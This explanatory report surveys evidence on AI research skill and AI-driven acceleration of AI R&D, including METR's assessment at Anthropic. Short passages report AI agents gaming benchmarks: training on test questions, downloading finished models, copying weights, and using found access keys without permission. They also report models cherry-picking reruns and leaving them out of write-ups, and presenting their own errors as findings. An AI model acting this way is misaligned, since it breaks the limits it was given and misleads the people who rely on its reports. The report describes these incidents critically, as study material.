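Someone who can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make such predictions on eight small problems from old data science competitions, such as recognising dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For each problem, three AI models proposed changes to a middling solution, 288 in all. They were asked for changes that would make the score worse as well as better, so that the set would include plenty of failures. Each model programmed the changes it proposed, and a computer scored the results. Five models then saw the original code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

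Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an *R*² of 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. In 82% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did worst, with an *R*² of 0.13 and the right direction in 69% of cases. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

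In a simple statistical model, a predictor's top-ranked idea gives √*R*² of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70%. A company could therefore use Opus 5.5's predictions to decide what to run first, but would lose a good deal of the possible gain by trusting them completely. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change to the dog breed classifier that both it and Opus 5.5 predicted would lower the score, but the change raised it by one standard deviation.

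Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and none could take more than 15 minutes, so predicting the results would save little time. They also didn't ask people to make predictions. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

Models seem to be getting gradually better at predicting experiment results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their own test. The newest models' accuracy is about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the best that random variation allows. If the trend since 2024 continued, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030. This is hard to reconcile with a skill that doubles every three months, unless most of the recent gain came from something other than better prediction, such as learning more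 from each result.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic compared Claude with its own researchers, using 129 moments from their Claude Code sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. It showed several Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, released about five months later, won 64%.

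These were moments when Anthropic already knew that the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their choices were poor. Nobody tried the suggestions either, so the judge could see the consequences of the researcher's choice but had to predict those of the model's suggestion.

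The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64%, because the moments and the method were the same for both models. A model at this level could already help a researcher who suspects a project has gone off course.

### Mistaking a fault for a finding

AI is less dependable at reading results. In the strongest human attempts at the single-chip contest, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned a bad idea partway through.

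Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a worse mistake. They gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards that apply to employees. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

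*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Bansal and colleagues found no such bias when models predicted the scores of their own ideas, so it may appear only when a model has to judge a whole piece of work without a number to predict. If so, companies can't rely on a model to choose the best of its own reports.

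OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which GPT-6 sometimes fails, also test how well an AI reads results, because a debugger has to work out what went wrong from odd behaviour. An AI that misdiagnoses a fault can waste every experiment that builds on the result.

### Choosing the problem

A research direction can take years to prove right or wrong, so Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, tested AI against experts' opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had confidently preferred one proposal to the other, and estimated that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time, and the other models did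 no better than chance.

However, before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time across all levels of confidence, barely better than chance. An AI can't learn much from experts who disagree, and the proposals they preferred may not be the ones that would have led to discoveries.

Other evidence also suggests that AI is better at designing studies than at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals in political economy with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In Epoch AI's October test, by contrast, models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. Both results could be true if AI can list good questions without knowing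 which one is best.

Finding a new method takes both skills. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement in the paper.

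### Go positions or rare events on the road

One view is that taste is pattern recognition and will improve as AI gets more capable in general, much as programs learned to judge positions in Go. Anthropic suggests that AI may lack taste for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Some of the tests support this view. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments, in which case the recent gains came from general progress. Thinking for longer also helps the strongest models. In Bansal and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5's *R*² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

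The opposing view is that people acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that the most instructive results are slow and rare. A laboratory completes only a few large training runs a year, while AlphaZero learned from millions of games. Lessons from one generation of models also may not hold for the next. On this view, an AI would learn taste as Waymo's cars learned about closed freeway lanes, by meeting each problem in the real world.

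*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) supports part of the second view. It covers more than 2,600 experiments on training and running language models. Models ranked new experiments much more accurately when they could consult the results of earlier ones, and this could help more than switching models or allowing more time to think. In repeated rounds of research, records of earlier experiments raised the best gain by 15.8% when they came from the same kind of problem and by 11.6% when they came from other kinds.

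But these results also show that useful feedback can be quick and inexpensive. The experiments took about 171,000 H100 hours. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, they would cost roughly $430,000, or about $160 per experiment. Most of the benefit carried over between problems. A large AI company has far more experiment records than this, and an AI can read all of them, which no researcher has time to do.

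Choosing experiments on a fixed problem is quite similar to Go, because every small experiment gives feedback and a company can run a great many. Choosing research directions and judging whether a small gain will carry over to a large model are more like driving. Getting feedback on either can take a whole training run, and none of these tests measured how fast AI is improving at them.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether those untested skills keep up. AI Futures uses the term *taste-only singularity* for progress that keeps accelerating through better taste alone, which happens if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurements into the AI Futures model in place of Kokotajlo's estimate. This raised the model's chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.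 Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments.

Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up greatly even if Claude never develops good research taste, because most progress comes from the routine scaling and fixing that Clark describes. A few people could choose the directions while AI does the rest, and each person would oversee far more work than a researcher does today.

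## What has AI contributed to machine learning engineering so far?

AI now does many machine learning tasks faster or better than skilled people when a computer can score the result, and companies already run code it has improved. It does much worse when asked to turn an open question into a finished piece of research.

### Three tests against people

In 2024 and 2025, researchers built three tests that compared AI with people at machine learning engineering. One of them, OpenAI's MLE-bench, uses 75 old contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor from a set of data. The contests' leaderboards show the score needed for a medal. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview reached at least bronze level in 16.9% of the contests. By early 2026, the best systems did so in more than half.

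METR's RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks. People and AI agents get the same starting code, the same way to score their progress, and a machine with one to six H100 chips. In 2024 the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

PaperBench, also from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 recent machine learning papers without the authors' code. Its marking scheme splits the work into more than 8,000 small items. The best agent in 2025 earned 21% of the marks. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning doctorates earned 41% in 48 hours, while o1 earned 27%. As in RE-Bench, the AI led at first and the people overtook it, here after about a day.

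People have probably lost most of that advantage on longer tasks. METR's 50% time horizon passed eight hours in February 2026 and is now about a working week, though that doesn't show that AI beats experts at such tasks. RE-Bench scores are also harder to trust now, because models copied the finished weights instead of training on one of its tasks, the fine-tuning script.

AI's ability to reproduce research has improved unevenly. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent given a paper's code and data can rerun everything and get the same results. Anthropic says success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Working from the paper alone is harder. When Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 the full text of a paper on a training method, it couldn't match the paper's result.

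Games were a better guide than driving to AI's progress on these tasks. A forecaster who compared AI research with games in 2024 would have expected AI to catch up on longer and longer scored tasks within a few years. One who compared it with driving would have treated the two-hour result as a good demonstration and expected the 32-hour gap to last most of a decade.

### Ten hours to train an assistant

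*Post-training* turns a model that can only continue a text into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can do this without human help. The agent gets a small language model, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark as far as it can. It chooses the data and the training method, and gets no starter code, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*. The test covers 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks.

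The overall score is a weighted average. The four models average 7.5% before post-training, and the versions post-trained by their own developers average 51.1%. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, closing 36% of that gap. Later in the year *PostTrainBench* reported a best score of 27.9%. In November *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, closing 66% and 72% of the gap. That comparison didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

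| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools correctly | 94 | 92 | 85 |
| School mathematics | 69 | 78 | 87 |
| Short programs | 64 | 59 | 71 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 32 | 36 |
| Health questions | 27 | 31 | 43 |
| Contest mathematics | 8 | 11 | 29 |
| Open-ended requests | 26 | 35 | 70 |

Agents already beat the developers at teaching a small model to call tools. They are furthest behind on open-ended requests, where quality is hard to define, and on contest mathematics, where a computer can check every answer, so ease of checking doesn't explain the whole pattern. The comparison is rough because the developers, unlike the agents, weren't limited to ten hours on one chip, but they were also building general assistants, while the agents could train each model for a single benchmark.

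*TrainExplorer* also shows how much an agent's results depend on the way it organises its work. Its system uses GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that scored 31.7% in Claude Code. There the model changed its training strategy only 9.5% of the time. It often changed several things at once, contrary to good experimental practice, so it couldn't tell which one had helped. The new system lets the model consult a library of more than 300 papers and makes it change one component at a time. With this system, the model switched strategy 37.5% of the time and scored seven points higher.

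Some agents in the original tests cheated. They trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or found someone's access keys and used them without permission to generate training data.

At the pace since March, agents would match the developers around the middle of 2027, much as AI caught up with human players in games. If progress instead follows the pattern of self-driving cars, the agents have covered the easy two thirds and the rest will take much longer. Eight months of scores show no slowdown yet, but they can't rule out that pattern.

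### Faster code

Some improvements found by AI are now used outside of tests. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on any problem where a program can score the answer. A language model proposes changes to some code, the system runs and scores each version, and the next proposals build on the best ones. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes the company's May 2025 announcement that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important piece of Gemini's code (a *kernel*) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

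The two percentages imply that this kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls this kind of limit Amdahl's law, meaning that speeding up one part of a process a hundredfold does little if the other parts stay just as slow. Still, saving 1% on a $500 million training run is worth $5 million.

OpenAI has reported a larger gain from GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies often speed up a large model by pairing it with a small one that guesses the next few words, which the large model checks all at once. GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of such a guesser, and the improvements made OpenAI's text generation over 15% more efficient. METR (2026) finds reports like these hard to compare with human effort, partly because people mostly publish successes.

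Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up training code. In eleven months, Claude's result rose from about 3 times the original speed, a little less than a skilled person manages in a working day, to about 52 times.

However, nobody outside Anthropic knows how far that person would get in a month. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that the result doesn't mean real training runs go 52 times faster. The gap between the models is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

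A public contest shows what AI can do when people have already removed most of the inefficiency. In the NanoGPT speedrun, anyone can try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives a very uncertain estimate that each 1% gain takes 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the 31-fold speedup, which equals about 345 compounded gains of 1%, would have taken about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

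AI agents contributed to four of the 77 records, each time working with a person. METR rated the originality of each record's idea, and none of these four rated near the top. One agent did find that the code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. Most of the recent records set by people were no more original, so four cases don't show that AI's ideas are less original than people's. The METR researcher also couldn't tell how many failed attempts the teams had made or how much guidance the agents had received.

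Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about a 21-fold speedup out of a total of 31-fold, so the deep ideas contributed a factor of only 1.5. This supports Anthropic's argument that most progress is routine work that AI can take over. But one of the deep ideas was Muon, a better method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which Chinese companies later used to train very large models. Most small tricks from a contest like this probably aren't adopted so widely.

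Agents have since improved on human results by working much longer. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes letting Codex and Claude Code work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents could change the optimiser, the schedules, the starting values and some settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, Claude had set a record of 2,930 steps, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990.

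Prime Intellect also ran a test in which the starting code took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 had closed 41% of that gap after one day and 82% after nearly nine days, so it kept finding improvements for much longer than the agents in RE-Bench did. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. The models may have read about some of the human tricks during training, which would inflate these scores.

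Optimising code is the part of AI research most like a game, so a forecaster who relied on games would have expected AI to surpass people there first. Anthropic's test fits that forecast very well. The speedrun fits it less well, because agents there are only somewhere near the level of the human contributors, who have worked on it for two years. A forecaster who relied on driving would have predicted that further gains take more work once the easy ones are gone, as the 10,000 runs illustrate. But each of those gains is still worth having, whereas a car that is slightly too unreliable is useless.

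Results from engineering work inside a company are more mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on *inference*, the software that runs a finished model. A program can test that software, so the failures probably come from its complexity.

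### Whole projects

A research project takes longer than any of these tasks, and someone has to decide what would count as an answer. In Anthropic's experiment on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, people decided this in advance, and Claude agents then did far better than two human researchers.

The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, ran the tests, and shared their findings with copies of themselves working in parallel. In total they worked perhaps ten times as long as the two people, though their computing cost only about $22 an hour. This is a true case of AI doing better than people on a research problem, but the agents had a score that defined success, as the rules of chess do for a chess program.

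Owen and Bye used the same score but required more originality, since their agents had to invent a training technique to match one in a paper they hadn't seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol did best, achieving 15% of the paper's gain. A more generous count gives Sol 35%, but the lower figure corrects for how much its method slowed training and excludes gains from outside the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain but reported an improvement.

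Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best outcome. The best of ten identical runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, so a useless method can look good. Both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns entirely. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the best result by rebuilding part of the technique from memory, and it didn't mention where the idea came from.

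The best-known attempt to automate the entire research process is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with university researchers and described in *Nature* in 2026. The system comes up with an idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and writes the paper. Chan and colleagues cite it as an early proof of concept because one of the papers it wrote passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference.

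Reviewers at the workshop knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. So the acceptance shows that a machine can carry out every stage and produce something that passes for modest human work. It is little evidence of whether the system can discover anything useful. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the conferences that host them. The team had picked three papers from a larger batch, and only one scored highly enough to be accepted. That paper reported that a training idea had not worked, which suited a workshop devoted to disappointing results. The team then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers.

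Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter test, and both of their agents' papers failed it. The researchers whose questions the agents had worked on reviewed the papers as if they had been submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in the field. According to R&D World, the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. The reviewers objected to weak experimental design, unsupported conclusions, little use of earlier work and prose that was very hard to read. One of them, David Africa, called the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the agents had settled on their methods after seeing the results.

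Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge another answer to it harshly. But the complaints match what Owen and Bye saw. In both studies the agents could run experiments but couldn't be relied on to report honestly what the experiments meant.

Driving is the better comparison for these projects so far. It would have predicted an impressive early demonstration, like the workshop paper, followed by a long period in which the work looks finished but contains faults that only an expert finds. Games would have predicted success where people supplied a score, as in the supervision experiment, but would have been too optimistic about the rest. It is unclear how long this period will last. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have, and in mathematics AI went from minor results to famous problems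 in little more than a year.

### Has discovery sped up?

If AI is making discoveries, the total number of discoveries should be growing faster. METR looked for this speedup in August 2026 by plotting public records in computer security, mathematics and the efficiency of algorithms. AI agents collected the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

Security showed a sharp change. METR counted reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use.

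| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts it | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times |

Most of the extra reports for cURL and OpenSSL credit AI. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's do, so something else may explain part of Microsoft's increase, or finders may not mention the AI they used. Many of the new flaws are minor. Of the 36 in cURL, 22 were rated low severity. The number of reported flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to have used grew by 10%, though attacks often come months after a report.

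METR saw some acceleration in mathematics but found it hard to measure. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers in July, about double the January figure, but a paper doesn't necessarily contain a discovery. AI had solved only three problems from well-known lists that year, which METR considered weak evidence. AI settled the question in the autumn by helping to solve two of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were open when METR published its note.

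The pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency showed no clear change. METR followed seven long-running measures, including the NanoGPT speedrun and the strength of the chess engine Stockfish. Better software has added about 50 Elo points a year to Stockfish since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a contest to train an image classifier in the fewest seconds, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

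METR calls this something of a puzzle. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used a simple model and very little computing power to improve the best known answers to all five optimisation problems they tried. The comparison with games doesn't explain it either. A computer can check a faster program about as easily as a security flaw or a formal proof, so that comparison would have predicted that all three fields sped up. The comparison with driving would have predicted little change in any of them, which was wrong for two of the three.

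One difference may be what counts as a success. A new vulnerability counts however small it is, and a large program may contain hundreds that nobody has looked for. A faster algorithm counts only if it beats the best one found in years of trying, and the next must beat that one. AI research involves both kinds of work. Finding bugs in training code is like looking for vulnerabilities, while improving a training method that a whole company has already tuned is more like adding Elo points to the chess engine Stockfish.

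METR suggests other explanations. People have spent heavily on searching for vulnerabilities, and in April Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them. AI may be worse at optimisation, or the records may be poor. Secrecy is the explanation that matters most for forecasts, because the public records could stay flat while progress inside the companies speeds up. A company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to publish it, and Anthropic limits how much help the public version of Fable 5 gives with building leading language models.

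## Is AI research already going faster inside the companies?

AI research is probably going faster at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before, and guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up. Google DeepMind examined its own progress the same month and found no significant change.

METR's estimate carries more weight than most because its staff worked inside Anthropic and saw data that the company doesn't publish.

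### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

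In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR assessed whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. The method is similar to Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each model has an ability *c* and each benchmark a difficulty *d*, and the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*))), where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The index uses the values that best fit all the known results. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's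 own. Little data links the two sets, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| Method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
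| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

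Unreleased models matter a good deal to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. He traces the published estimates from at least 1.5 in the system card (the document a company issues about a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.7 in a Haiku model's card, to METR's 1.9. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

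METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up when it began in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's team had some disagreements. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

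### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR could only list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Readers can follow the argument from the index but can't check the 80% figure. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

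Bot Mutiny lists some further weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. They declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

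METR concluded that Anthropic's public report in August understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, even though a company about to sell shares to the public might be suspected of exaggerating its progress. In that report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

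The factor of two matters because it appears in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

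### Why doubling the pace takes so much labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires a labour uplift several times larger than twofold, because labour is only one input to software progress and software is only one input to overall progress.

The growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrate the second limit. Bigger training runs add about 0.65 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year and better algorithms add about 0.48, for a total of 1.13. If AI doubled that total to 2.26 while training runs grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to contribute 1.61, which is 3.4 times their old rate.

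Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power as well as people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour and *C* is experiment compute. If AI makes labour ten times as productive and experiment compute stays on its old path, software progress rises by 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times. The extra ideas have to share the same chips. The table works this through for other uplifts, with the growth rates above. It ignores diminishing returns and assumes that scores on the index rise in step with effective compute.

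| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 | 3.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |

So METR's 1.9 corresponds to an uplift of about eight, if AI labour did everything.

Cotra reaches a similar answer with rounder numbers. She thinks software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster to double the overall pace, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Because she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, the labour uplift is the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

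She then accounts for diminishing returns. A company whose software progress triples for a year uses up three years' worth of easy discoveries. Normally it would have had two more years to hire people and buy chips before it faced the harder ones. AI has to make up for that missing growth, so the uplift must keep rising just to hold the new pace. This takes her estimate for today to about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

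Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times the staff would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts Anthropic could have achieved this uplift by hiring any number of people.

### Are researchers really ten times faster?

Anthropic's staff say that their research is already going faster. In informal reports that Cotra cites, they put their uplift from internal models at about 12, which agrees well with her estimate. But the programmers in METR's first developer trial also believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

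The company's code records are firmer evidence. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with AI writing most of it. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on lines of code regardless of their quality.

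Kwa used this eightfold rise to estimate that AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's staff. He assumed that a line of AI code is worth as much as a line from before 2025, and he applied several standard economic models because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Every model showed output more than doubling from coding agents alone. According to the table, a doubling would raise the overall pace by only a fifth. Because his estimate is a lower bound, it is consistent with anything from a mild acceleration to the one METR estimates. To make the overall pace 1.9 times faster through labour alone, researchers would have to do everything, including thinking, about eight times faster.

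METR has also begun to measure uplift by experiment. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compares two AI models, not AI with unaided work, and the task has a clear numerical score. But the result is randomised and doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own speed, and a gain of that size from changing models makes a large total uplift on this kind of work easier to believe.

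### More chips

Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have more ideas to test, so each extra chip becomes more valuable. A sensible company would then increase its experiment compute by the same factor. Software progress would rise by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*, with AI labour directly accounting for only 55% of the gain. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute.

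METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but that doesn't cover the computation used for experiments. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, some of the staff METR interviewed also pointed to compute. One said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another was limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

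The argument assumes that Anthropic can get more chips at a constant price, but it has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training runs and customers. Tadepalli answers that AI's share gets back to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic was merely slow to reallocate its chips, because he thinks companies like it are preoccupied with allocating them. Neither answer is a measurement, and the records that would settle the question are private.

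His argument changes the implied uplift more than it changes AI's importance. If experiment compute grew in step, an uplift of about 3 would be enough to produce METR's 1.9. The staff's figure of 12 would then imply a pace more than five times the old one, which nobody has observed. So either the staff overestimate their uplift, experiment compute didn't keep up with it, or diminishing returns are already severe.

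The dispute is partly about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had given them more to do, the purchase was also an effect of AI. The difference still matters to a forecaster, because a company can start a thousand more copies of a model in an afternoon but can't make a thousand more chips that quickly.

### A late arrival?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation for Anthropic's recent speed-up that doesn't involve AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. According to nostalgebraist, this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement suddenly doubled. Since each company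 sped up once, by a similar amount, and coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have plausibly caused OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic's could be the same change happening later.

A company that had just caught up with a change the others had already made would show a bigger acceleration than the industry as a whole, which fits METR's figures of 1.9 for the company and 1.4 for the industry. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

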